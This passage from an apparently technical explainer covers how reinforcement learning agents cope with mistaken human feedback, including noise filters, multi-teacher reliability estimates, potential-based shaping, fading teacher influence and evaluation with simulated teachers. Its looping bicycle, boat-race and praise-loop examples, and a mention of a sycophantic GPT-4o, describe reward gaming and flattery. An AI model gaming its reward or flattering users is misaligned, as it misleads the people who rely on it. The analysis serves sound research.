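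The clean judgements are the outside information. Suppose the designer of the recycling robot takes them from the council's new list, and one of them is about a yoghurt pot. The classifier learns that recycling pots is wrong, so the teacher's "good" gets a high loss and the program reverses it. If the clean set contains nothing like a yoghurt pot, the classifier has to learn about pots from the teacher. She always rates recycling them "good", so that label soon has a low loss, and the program will reverse a correct "bad" from someone else.

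### How well the filter worked

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on pole balancing, the spacecraft landing and the door task, with limited feedback and ten runs per setting. They compared it with two versions of Deep COACH that also received clean judgements. One received the same number as the classifier, on states and actions it happened to visit, and the other received the classifier's exact training set. This makes the comparison fair, because the clean data alone could otherwise explain an improvement.

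With 30% of the feedback wrong, CANDERE-COACH beat both versions of Deep COACH in all three tasks, and neither of them reached the 200 points that count as a success in the landing task. At 40%, CANDERE-COACH still scored highest in every task, but its performance was unstable in pole balancing and it ended below 200 points in the landing task. At 20%, it had little advantage in the two easier tasks, because Deep COACH with the classifier's clean set also did well.

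Reversing suspect verdicts was essential in the harder tasks. When the program only discarded them, it did little better than the baselines in the door task and failed in the landing task. The same filter also helped Deep TAMER at an error rate of 30% and, to a lesser extent, at 40%.

These results depend on conditions that real teaching may not meet. The simulated teacher was equally likely to err on every verdict, each state and action had only one correct verdict, and the algorithm was given the true error rate. If the algorithm is set for a 10% error rate when the true rate is 40%, it keeps 90% of the verdicts, and at least a third of those are wrong.

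A designer could estimate the teacher's error rate by asking her to judge the clean examples too, but a small set gives only a rough estimate. If the teacher gets 9 out of 30 wrong, her true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to nearly 50%.

The algorithm tolerates some mistakes in the clean set. In pole balancing, it still did well when 10% or 20% of the starting judgements were wrong, but noticeably worse when 30% were. It can therefore start with the teacher's own unchecked judgements if she is fairly accurate and her errors are random, although the filter is also least necessary in that case.

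### Errors that follow a pattern

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME, an existing filter that learns from choices between pairs of clips, on errors that are more likely on some pairs than on others. RIME was designed for errors that are equally likely on every pair. It compares each choice with the reward model's prediction, keeps choices that fit and reverses some that do not.

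*Feature-dependent noise* means errors whose probability depends on what the clips show. In one version, the simulated teacher made errors on clips that resembled each other. In another, it made errors when the robot used much more force in one clip than in the other. In a third, it made errors where the reward model was least certain. The table shows the average scores of three simulated robots when 30% of choices were wrong.

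| Where the errors fell | Walker | Half-cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with equal probability | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On clips with very different force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Where the reward model was unsure | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On similar clips where it was also unsure | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Patterned errors did more harm than uniform ones in the half-cheetah and the quadruped, but not in the walker. Each score is an average of only five runs, with standard deviations from about 70 to 230 points, so many of the differences are uncertain. The clearest difference is in the half-cheetah, where errors in the reward model's uncertain region cut the score by more than half. At 40% error, the half-cheetah learned almost nothing with these errors but still scored 309 with uniform ones.

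RIME finds errors by their disagreement with the reward model, so it probably misses them where the model has no firm prediction. Training on a missed error then moves the model towards the mistake. Errors on similar clips are often less serious because similar clips usually deserve similar rewards.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. Under patterned errors, RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases for the half-cheetah, 63% for the walker and 56% for the quadruped. They take this as evidence that using a filter can be worse than using none. But four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the half-cheetah result counts against RIME.

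No people took part, so the study does not show what patterns human errors follow. People are likely to make mistakes on similar clips, but they cannot see where the reward model is unsure. In a small test with language models as teachers, one model got 46% of its choices wrong in pole balancing, and most of these errors were between similar images. The agent still did far better than with the same share of uniform errors. A teacher's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the errors will do.

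### Estimating a separate error rate for each response

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes account of such patterns by estimating how likely an error is on each response. It is meant for chatbot reward models that learn from verdicts on single responses, such as likes. People rarely misjudge a response that plainly breaks an instruction, but they can more easily misjudge one that involves a trade-off, such as between practical help and sympathy.

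Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that a good response $x$ gets a bad verdict, and $\nu(x)$ the probability that a bad one gets a good verdict. Pan and colleagues point out that the feedback alone does not generally reveal these rates, so they add a small set of clean verdicts. A neural network guesses both rates for each response, and the program uses them to correct the observed verdict $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

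$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \nu(x)}{1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)}$$

This is the correction from Wang and colleagues, but with separate rates for each response. The program then matches the corrected verdicts with clean verdicts on similar responses and adjusts its guesses of the rates to bring the matched verdicts closer together. Once the guesses are good enough, it trains the reward model with a loss function corrected in the same way.

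In the tests, Pan and colleagues treated the original ratings in three public datasets as correct. They left 5% of the training data unchanged and reversed some of the remaining verdicts, with a probability that depended on another model's score for the response. The table shows $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions of the correct verdicts and 0 for a model that always predicts their average.

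| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best other method without clean data | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best other method with clean data | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Separate error rates clearly helped. The clean data may have mattered less, since the best method that used none came fairly close. Better reward models also led to safer chatbots. On a test of resistance to harmful requests, one small language model's safety score rose from 0.67 with the uncorrected reward model to 0.79 with CleanRM, and another's rose from 0.52 to 0.70.

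The method requires $\mu(x) + \nu(x)$ to be less than 1 for every response, so a good verdict must be more likely when the response is good than when it is bad. The recycling teacher fails this condition because she always approves of recycling a yoghurt pot, which is always wrong. This makes $\nu$ equal to 1, and the formula does not work. CleanRM can allow for responses that people often misjudge, but not for ones that they usually misjudge. For those, the designer would have to discard the feedback and use the clean verdict itself.

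Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean verdicts from expert checks or repeated annotation. But if all the raters share an outdated belief, repeated annotation would leave it in the "clean" set.

### Combining several teachers

A designer who has no judgements known to be correct can partly check several teachers against one another. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extended Advise to estimate each teacher's $C$, the probability that her labels are correct.

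The program alternates between two estimates. It first works out the probability $P$ that an action is right, and then updates the teacher's reliability to

$$C = \frac{P h^+ + (1-P) h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels she has given that action. If $P$ is 0.9 and she said "right" eight times and "wrong" twice, the new estimate is 0.74. The program repeats this until the numbers settle, and averages over the states and actions that the agent encounters.

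As in Advise, a "right" label then multiplies the odds that an action is right by $C/(1-C)$, and a "wrong" label divides them by it. If the odds start even, a "right" label from a teacher with $C = 0.9$ and a "wrong" label from one with $C = 0.6$ bring them to 9/1.5, or six to one. A "right" label from a teacher with $C = 0.2$ divides the odds by four, so the program treats it as evidence that the action is wrong.

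Yamagata and colleagues tested this in a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated teachers, whose labels were correct between 20% and 90% of the time. The agent's estimates of their accuracy converged to the true values, and it learned faster than an agent that assumed 80% for everyone. But the agent also received the game's reward and used what it had learned from that reward to calculate $P$, which is how it could tell a teacher who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 20% of the time. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, also relies on an environment reward, and adds a rule for asking teachers only about the actions the agent is least sure of.

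Without an environment reward, the program has to use how often the teachers agree. Erskine and colleagues trace the general idea to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979, and cite a recent method by Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern that applies related ideas to crowds of people when there is no environment reward. Suppose each teacher makes independent mistakes and reverses praise as often as blame. If teachers 1 and 2 agree on a share $A_{12}$ of the actions, then

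$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2C_1 - 1)(2C_2 - 1)$$

Three teachers give three such equations, which narrow their reliabilities to two possible sets. If the pairs agree 74%, 58% and 56% of the time, the teachers could be right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, or 10%, 20% and 40%. To choose between these sets, the designer has to assume that most of the teachers are right more often than wrong.

A simpler option is to give everyone an equal vote. Ji and Chen combined 50 Pref-GUIDE reward models, each trained on one person's feedback. The models voted on which of two behaviours was better, and a final reward model learned from the average vote. In the two more complex games, this worked better than training a single model on everyone's feedback, which mixes contradictory judgements of similar behaviour. It also worked better than recording only which behaviour won, because the average shows how divided the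 vote was.

Weighting these people by agreement might not have helped much. The 15 who scored highest on cognitive tests gave feedback that trained better agents, but their models voted with the winning side about as often as the 15 lowest scorers' models did. Each group made up 30% of the voters and cast 29% to 31% of the winning votes in every game.

### When the teachers share a mistake

Methods based on agreement fail if the teachers are wrong about the same things. Suppose three people teach the recycling robot about 100 kinds of rubbish, and the council has recently changed the rules for 30 of them. Two teachers use the old list and get only those 30 wrong, while the third uses the new list and gets all 100 right.

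The first two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third 70% of the time. If the program applies the equations above to these figures and assumes that most teachers are better than chance, it estimates that the first two are right 100% of the time and the third 70%. In fact, the third is right 100% of the time and the first two 70%, so the robot will ignore the only teacher who knows the current rules. An equal vote also goes against the third teacher on the 30 disputed kinds, by two to one. Adding more teachers with the old list makes the program more confident in its error, because it counts each of them as independent evidence.

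The disagreement is still useful, because the designer can look up only the 30 kinds of rubbish in dispute, instead of all 100, to find out which teacher to trust. If the third teacher had also used the old list, all three would have agreed about everything, and their feedback would have given the designer no reason to check.

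## How much protection does a true reward give?

A correct environment reward can make up for a mistaken teacher, but only if the agent's final behaviour depends on that reward alone. Adding human reward to it does not ensure this. In the maze experiment by Najar and colleagues, the robot learned from the environment reward alone, but not when it also received random feedback. It is safer to let the teacher influence which actions the agent tries and to reduce that influence over time. Mistakes in the environment reward can still mislead the agent.

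### Adding the two rewards

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with extra reward for making progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, and the environment rewarded it only for reaching the bottom right. An adviser gave +1 for every move right or down. When the agent learned from the sum of the two rewards, its performance got worse during training.

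Every move the adviser praised led towards the goal. But with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, walking straight there takes 38 moves and gives a discounted return of about 32.4, nearly all of it from praise. Stepping right and left forever earns praise on every other move and gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3, so the environment reward, though correct, is too small to make reaching the goal the better choice.

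### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are always safe. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent then receives the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

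Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ never changes which policies are best, whatever the potentials. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy in some environment. As Bahrpeyma points out, others may still be harmless in a particular task, but showing this requires further assumptions about it.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These cancel, so after $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

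$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the path never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, so the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever route the agent takes.

Suppose square 3 of the corridor has a potential of 2, square 4 has 3 and the door has 0, with γ = 0.9. Stepping left from square 4 adds 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 to the reward, and stepping back adds 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. One lap therefore adds −1.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.57, and looping forever adds −0.57/(1 − 0.81) = −3. Going through the door from square 4 also adds 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. Since the potentials add the same amount either way, the environment reward of 1 at the door makes going through it the better choice.

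The potential has to be zero wherever a run ends. If the run could also end at a stairwell, and the designer left a potential of 4 there, falling down the stairs would give the agent 3.6 more reward than it should, which is more than the door is worth.

For a Q-learning agent that stores its values in a table, adding $F$ has the same effect as initializing the estimated value of every action in $s$ to $\Phi(s)$. A misleading potential therefore only gives the agent bad initial estimates, which the environment reward corrects as the agent gains experience. The correction can take a long time, and Bahrpeyma cites research in which potential-based shaping made performance substantially worse.

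### Turning praise into a potential

A potential assigns a value to each state, whereas a teacher usually rates actions. Without discounting, potential-based rewards always add up to zero over any loop that returns to its starting state. The people who taught the virtual dog gave an average of +1.20 for its six-step loop, so no potential could have produced their feedback.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried using a trained TAMER model's highest predicted human reward for any action in a state as that state's potential. In the corridor, a good teacher gives +1 for stepping right in every square, so every square gets the same potential and the robot learns nothing from the potential about which way to go. In their Mountain Car experiments, this method had less influence than any other they tried. They conclude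 that human reward mainly shows which action is better in a given state and gives little information about which states are better. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which only compares actions.

Making the potential depend on the action as well as the state does not solve the problem. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage an action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. When the agent goes from one state to the other and repeats the action, the potentials cancel, so the encouragement disappears.

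Harutyunyan and colleagues' own method learns a potential from the advice. While the agent learns its task, a second value function learns the discounted sum of the advice with its sign reversed, and its latest estimates serve as the potentials. Once these estimates settle, the extra reward equals the original advice on average. In the 20-by-20 grid, the agent reached the goal and learned much faster than without advice. The researchers claimed that the method could never change the best policy if the potentials started at zero.

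Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. At time $t$, the extra reward shifts the value of each action by its current potential, not its initial one:

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi_t(s,a)$$

The shift can differ between actions, so it can change which one looks best.

They demonstrated this in a grid of four squares with a discount factor of γ = 0.3, where reaching the goal earned 1 and a bad adviser gave +1 for every step away from it. For an agent next to the goal, stepping in is worth 1, but stepping away and back forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, if the agent receives the advice in full. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even when it explored more.

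Adding $\Phi_t$ back before each choice fixed this, but then good advice slowed the agent down. When advice is always positive, the potentials keep getting more negative. The amount the program adds back is therefore more negative than the one it used for the extra reward, which discourages the actions the adviser recommends.

The two aims conflict. If an extra reward matches the advice on average, an agent that maximises that reward also maximises the advice, including its mistakes.

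### Guiding the agent's choices

The conversion was one of eight ways of combining human and environment reward that Knox and Stone tested under the name TAMER+RL. In each, a person had already trained a TAMER model $\hat{H}$, and a new agent then learned Mountain Car from the environment reward of −1 per step with help from the model. Three of the methods reduce the model's influence over time:

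| Method | How it uses the model |
|---|---|
| Adding to the reward | The agent learns from $R + w\hat{H}$ |
| Action biasing | The agent learns $Q$ from $R$ alone, but takes the action with the highest $Q + w\hat{H}$ |
| Letting the model choose | With probability $p$, the agent takes the action that $\hat{H}$ rates highest; otherwise it chooses for itself |

After every run, the program multiplied $w$ or $p$ by 0.98, which halves it about every 34 runs.

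Knox and Stone tested one model from a roughly average trainer and one from the best of 19 trainers, and let each agent learn for 500 runs. With both models, agents using action biasing collected the most reward, followed by agents that let the model choose actions. With the best trainer's model, only these two methods led to more reward than a TAMER agent collected by following the model throughout. Agents using the method that adds to the reward also did better than the unaided agent. Influencing the agent's choice seemed to work better than letting the model make it, since action biasing led to significantly more reward. Knox and Stone reported each method's results at the best of several initial weights, so a designer who has to guess the weight might get worse results.

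### Why fading helps

Fading the teacher's weight can make an error temporary that would otherwise last. Suppose that, according to the environment reward, the right action is worth 2 more than the wrong one, but the teacher's model rates the wrong action 2 higher. With action biasing and an initial weight of 10, the wrong action starts 18 points ahead, and the agent would never switch if the weight stayed at 10. If the weight shrinks by 2% each run, the agent switches to the right action once 10 × 0.98ⁿ drops below 1, which takes 114 runs. Doubling the initial weight adds about 34 runs.

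This works only if the agent sometimes tries the right action while the teacher still has influence, because otherwise it cannot learn what that action is worth. The agent also needs another reward to learn from, because fading out human reward does not by itself correct the teacher's mistakes.

How long a mistake lasts also depends on where it is stored. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011), two of the researchers trained the agent while it was also learning from the environment reward. They started after 0, 20 or 60 runs and stopped ten runs later. The program increased the trainer's influence in situations where she had recently given feedback, then let it decay, rather than following a fixed schedule.

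Action biasing beat the unaided agent at every starting time. Adding human reward to the environment reward helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 runs after training ended and took about another 100 runs to recover. When the rewards are added together, predicted praise becomes part of the agent's values, and learning spreads it to earlier actions even after the teacher has left. Action biasing leaves the values unaffected as the teacher's influence fades, because they come from the environment reward alone.

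Knox and colleagues also describe the difference in terms of discounting. Adding human reward to the environment reward gives both the same discount factor, which was 1 in this task. Action biasing in effect gives human reward a discount factor of 0, while the agent still takes future environment reward into account. This avoids the loops that form when an agent adds up praise over time.

Behboudian and colleagues combine fading with advice that looks ahead. Their method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), learns one value function from the environment reward and another from the advice. The agent chooses actions using a weighted sum of the two, and the advice's weight falls to zero in equal steps. In the four-square grid, the agent found the shortest route even with the bad adviser. Good advice sped up learning in both that grid and the larger one, and in the task of balancing a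 pole on a cart.

How quickly advice should fade depends on how good it is. In the four-square grid, it was best to remove bad advice after about 5 runs and good advice after about 50. A designer who does not know how good the teacher is has to accept either a longer delay from bad advice or less benefit from good advice.

The environment reward can also help set the weight given to an extra reward. Bahrpeyma describes *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), in which a program adjusts this weight according to how it affects the environment reward the agent collects. In the paper's experiments, the program learned to use helpful extra rewards and ignore harmful ones, but the method has no proof that the best policy stays the same.

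### Checking feedback against results

Fading discards correct and incorrect feedback alike. REPaIR, by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, instead uses the environment reward to judge each piece of feedback. They define correct feedback $F^*(s,a)$ as feedback that leads to the best policy for the environment reward $R$, so that better actions get higher ratings. The teacher's actual feedback is $F(s,a) = \Gamma(F^*(s,a))$, where $\Gamma$ stands for her errors. REPaIR tries to undo $\Gamma$:

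1. At the end of each run, the program adds up the environment reward.
2. For each combination of state, action and feedback that occurred, it records the highest total of any run containing that combination, $R_{\max}$.
3. It calculates how much to trust praise for that action:

$$t = \frac{R_{\max} - \text{lowest } R_{\max}}{\text{highest } R_{\max} - \text{lowest } R_{\max}}$$

4. For blame, the trust is 1 minus this number.
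5. It keeps the feedback if the trust is above an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is below a lower one, and drops it otherwise.

The idea is that an action cannot be disastrous if it was part of one of the best runs.

In the simulated task, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare that it had finished. It earned 100 for finishing correctly, −10 for finishing incorrectly and −1 for every other step, so a perfect run earned 94. Suppose the recorded totals range from −16 to 94, and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.35, as in one of the experiments. If the agent finishes with five objects in place, it earns at most −15. Praise for finishing there has a trust of 0.01, so REPaIR turns it into blame. If the best run containing a step earned 60, blame for that step has a trust of 0.31, so REPaIR drops it.

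The rule is much worse at detecting actions that merely waste time. If the agent puts an object in a bin, takes it out again and then does everything right, it still earns 92. Blaming the agent for taking the object out is correct, but that feedback has a trust of only 0.02, and REPaIR turns it into praise.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR with a simulated teacher who was right in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of states. They added REPaIR to three methods (action biasing, letting the TAMER model choose, and Advise) and kept the initial trust in the teacher at 0.8. They compared each combination with the same method alone, run at ten different trust settings. The table shows the share of these settings that REPaIR significantly beat, followed by the share that significantly beat REPaIR.

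| States with correct feedback | Letting the model choose | Action biasing | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% / 20% | 70% / 20% | 50% / 40% |
| 20% | 70% / 20% | 70% / 10% | 60% / 0% |
| 40% | 80% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 60% | 0% / 40% | 30% / 40% | 50% / 30% |
| 80% | 0% / 40% | 30% / 30% | 50% / 20% |
| 100% | 30% / 50% | 10% / 60% | 60% / 30% |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that REPaIR matched or improved performance at five of the six accuracy levels (83.33%) for each TAMER method and at all six (100%) for Advise. They counted a level as a success if REPaIR was not significantly worse than most of the ten settings. By this standard, REPaIR succeeded at the 60% and 80% levels when the model chose actions, although it beat none of the settings and lost to four.

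REPaIR clearly helped when the teacher was wrong in most states. But Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that it beat ordinary Q-learning, which uses no teacher, only when the teacher was right in at least 60% of states (80% when the model chose actions). REPaIR is most useful to a designer who doesn't know how accurate the teacher is, because one who does can do better by choosing the right trust setting.

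REPaIR was also tested on a real robot arm that had to grasp a cup. A camera system gave positive feedback for movements towards the cup, but the gripper completely hid the cup in a quarter of the positions. Advise with REPaIR scored 1,788.3 on a measure of total reward over 40 runs, compared with 1,680.2 for Advise with high trust in the feedback and 1,026.7 with low trust. With only five repetitions of each, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

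### Two policies for continuous movements

Most of these methods choose from a short list of actions, but a robot's motors can move by any amount. Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022), in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, designed CAIR for such tasks. It trains one neural network on the teacher's "good" and "bad" signals and another on the environment reward. Each network proposes an average action, and CAIR blends them:

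$$\mu = \Delta\,\mu_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\Delta)\,\mu_{\text{environment}}$$

The weight Δ increases as the two policies move apart, up to a limit κ that the designer sets. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the networks strongly disagree. If the teacher's network proposes a force of 1 and the other proposes 0.2, the average is 0.6. A bad teacher can therefore have the full influence that κ allows for as long as the networks disagree. But her mistakes do not enter the network trained on the environment reward the way they would if her feedback were added to that reward, so CAIR can still learn the best policy if she stops giving feedback.

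In one simulated task, a robot had to push a ball to any of four corners, and the environment rewarded it only when the ball was there. A program acting as the teacher praised the robot whenever it pushed the ball, in any direction. CAIR succeeded half the time after about 25 minutes and did much better than the algorithms that learned without a teacher. The robot learned to push from the praise and learned where to push from the environment reward. DQN-TAMER received similar feedback, plus praise for reaching a corner, but did little better than chance.

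In the other task, a two-legged walker learned faster with CAIR at first, but some ordinary algorithms later overtook it. Sheidlower and colleagues suspect the simulated teacher caused this. The teacher praised visible forward movement, so once the walker could walk, almost everything it did earned praise and the feedback carried little information. They have not tested CAIR with human teachers or a real robot.

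### When the agent rarely reaches the reward

The environment reward can correct a teacher's mistakes only after the agent has collected enough reward. Until the agent happens to finish the bin task correctly, the most it can earn is −10, by declaring itself finished immediately. During this period, REPaIR treats praise for giving up as fully reliable and turns justified blame for giving up into praise. The method therefore offers the least protection when success is rare.

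Knox and Stone expect human feedback to be most useful when the agent must explore for a long time before earning any informative reward, or when the environment reward is noisy. Those are also the tasks in which it takes longest to detect a bad teacher from the reward.

### When the written reward is wrong

All these methods treat the environment reward as correct. If it leaves out something the teacher cares about, they treat her objections as errors. Suppose the hospital robot earns 100 for reaching the ward and loses 1 per step, and the shorter corridor is the one where patients are sleeping. The teacher presses "bad" when the robot turns that way. With action biasing, the robot avoids the corridor until her influence fades, then starts using it and wakes the patients. With REPaIR, the highest-scoring runs go through that corridor, so the program converts her "bad" into positive feedback.

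The agent in Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's boat race collected targets instead of finishing because the written reward encouraged it to. A person watching could press "good" when the boat moved along the course and "bad" when it turned back for more targets, and her feedback would steer a TAMER agent that learned only from it toward finishing. Replacing the written reward with her feedback would fix the fault in this case, and fading out her feedback in favor of the written reward would bring it back. In Ji and Chen's more complex games, human feedback actually outperformed a reward written by experts, though with some help from a sparse game reward.

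A person can also override the reward only where it matters most. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into the lava, a person blocks the move and sends it a reward of −200 or less, so it learns to avoid the lava without falling in. The designer's reward already included a −200 penalty for lava, but the procedure would work even if the designer had forgotten it, because the agent receives the person's reward instead.

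The person does not have to be exactly right. Suppose her estimate of each action's value is off by at most β, and she blocks every action that she rates more than 2β below her top-rated action. Abel and colleagues show that she never blocks the truly best action, and that every action she allows has a true value within 4β of the best action's. With β = 5, she blocks anything she rates more than 10 points below her top-rated action, and every action she allows is within 20 points of the best.

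However, a block can make a larger mistake permanent. If the mail robot's teacher wrongly believes that the lift is broken and blocks the robot whenever it heads there, the robot can never find out that the lift works.

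## How can the risk be measured before the agent is relied on?

A designer can measure the risk by training the agent on feedback alone in a task where the correct reward is already known, then using that reward to score the agent. With a program that imitates a flawed teacher, the designer can repeat this test hundreds of times with different mistakes. Checking how well the reward model predicts feedback is not enough, because a model that predicts almost every judgement correctly can still train an agent that fails.

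### Scoring the agent on a hidden reward

Knox and Stone scored their TAMER agents by the task's true reward, which was hidden from the agents during training. A low score is hard to interpret alone, because the cause may be a hard task rather than poor feedback. The designer therefore also needs to train a second agent on the true reward with the same algorithm. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for agents that learn from comparisons, divides the average true return of the agent trained on feedback by that of the agent trained on the true reward.

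This ratio gives the agent credit for what it could do before training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, subtract the starting score from both:

$$\frac{J(\text{trained on feedback}) - J(\text{untrained})}{J(\text{trained on true reward}) - J(\text{untrained})}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward. Suppose an untrained robot completes 20% of its deliveries, and training on the hidden reward raises this to 80%. If training on feedback raises it to 50%, the ratio is 0.5. If training on feedback lowers it to 10%, the ratio is −0.17. Dividing 10% by 80% would give 0.125, which doesn't show that training made the robot worse.

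A low score may also mean that the learning algorithm failed to maximise the learned reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) checks for this by scoring both agents with the learned reward. If the agent that is worse at the task gets the higher learned reward, the fault is in the learned reward rather than the algorithm.

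### When there is no reward to hide

When nobody can write down a reward, the designer needs another measure that does not depend on the training feedback. The simplest is a success check, which records whether the task was finished. *Event2Reward* (2026) tested a learned model of robot behaviour on recordings of 46 successful and 93 failed attempts, counting a comparison as correct if the model ranked the success above the failure. A success check ignores how the agent finished the task, so the hospital robot that wakes the patients would still pass.

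Experts can judge that too, but only if they don't share the teacher's blind spots. They should not have given any of the training feedback, and they need information the teacher lacked, such as a second camera angle or the council's current list. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o, which counted thumbs-up ratings, was not independent in this sense.

Delayed outcomes can expose mistakes that everyone shares. If the recycling plant rejects loads because of yoghurt pots, the designer learns that the teacher was wrong, even if every expert agreed with her. But these outcomes may arrive only after the agent is in use, and other factors can affect them.

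### Five imperfect teachers

In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) argue for doing early tests with simulated teachers because testing with people is slow and expensive, people differ, and someone who has learned about the task during one experiment can't repeat it under the same conditions.

B-Pref starts with a perfect teacher, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and changes one thing at a time to make five imperfect teachers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted these to yes-or-no feedback in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. Their simulated users give each clip a score $S$ between 0 and 1 and call it "good" if $S$ is above 0.5. In the table, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the true rewards of two clips, each $H$ steps long.

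| Teacher | Comparing two clips | Judging one clip |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Prefers clip 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(R_1-R_2)})$, where β = 1 | Says "good" with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(S-0.5)})$ |
| Myopic | Compares $\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t$, where γ = 0.9 | Recalculates $S$ with more weight on later steps |
| Mistaken | Reverses the correct answer with probability ε = 0.1 | Reverses the correct label with probability ε |
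| Skipping | Gives no answer if both $R_1$ and $R_2$ are below a threshold | Gives no answer with a fixed probability |
| Undecided | Declares a tie if $\lvert R_1-R_2\rvert$ is below a threshold | Gives a label of 0.5 if $\lvert S-0.5\rvert$ is below a threshold |

The myopic teacher's γ reduces the weight of earlier steps, unlike an agent's discount factor, which reduces the weight of later ones. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten get about 65% of the weight. For the skipping and undecided teachers, B-Pref sets the threshold at a tenth of what the current agent earns over the length of a clip, so the threshold rises as the agent improves.

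Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. With a four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided teachers were more useful than the perfect one, probably because the perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good or equally useless.

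Tien and colleagues found instead that skipping did serious harm. Their agents learned from a fixed set of comparisons, so if the teacher never judged the worst behaviour, the reward model could not learn about it later. In B-Pref, the teacher was shown new behaviour throughout training. This difference may explain the conflicting results, but neither paper tests it.

### Why stochastic and mistaken teachers do different damage

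Suppose the true rewards of two clips differ by 0.2, because one robot walks slightly faster. Those of another pair differ by 5, because one robot falls over. With β = 1, the stochastic teacher gets the close pair wrong 45% of the time and the clear pair 0.7% of the time. The mistaken teacher gets each wrong 10% of the time. If someone acted on their answers, the average loss would be:

| | Close pair | Clear pair |
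|---|---|---|
| Stochastic teacher | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Mistaken teacher | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The stochastic teacher makes it hard to learn fine distinctions, such as between walking well and walking badly, while the mistaken teacher sometimes prefers falling to walking.

Stochastic and mistaken teachers also affect the reward model differently. The usual model assumes that the teacher is stochastic and infers the difference in reward between two clips from how often she prefers each one. Given enough answers from a stochastic teacher, it recovers the differences of 0.2 and 5. The mistaken teacher prefers the better clip 90% of the time in both pairs, so the model would infer a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, for each. Two small improvements in speed would then seem to outweigh a fall, when it should take more than 25. In practice, a reward model fits many overlapping clips at once, which limits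 this distortion.

A stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. In the yes-or-no version, $S - 0.5$ is never more than 0.5, so at β = 1 the teacher's labels are close to random, and even the best possible clip is labeled "bad" 38% of the time. Kim and colleagues picked one of the five kinds of noise at random for each label, at two strengths that changed 16% and 28% of the labels overall. A designer who borrows their value of β should first check what error rate it produces.

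### Varying the teacher's traits

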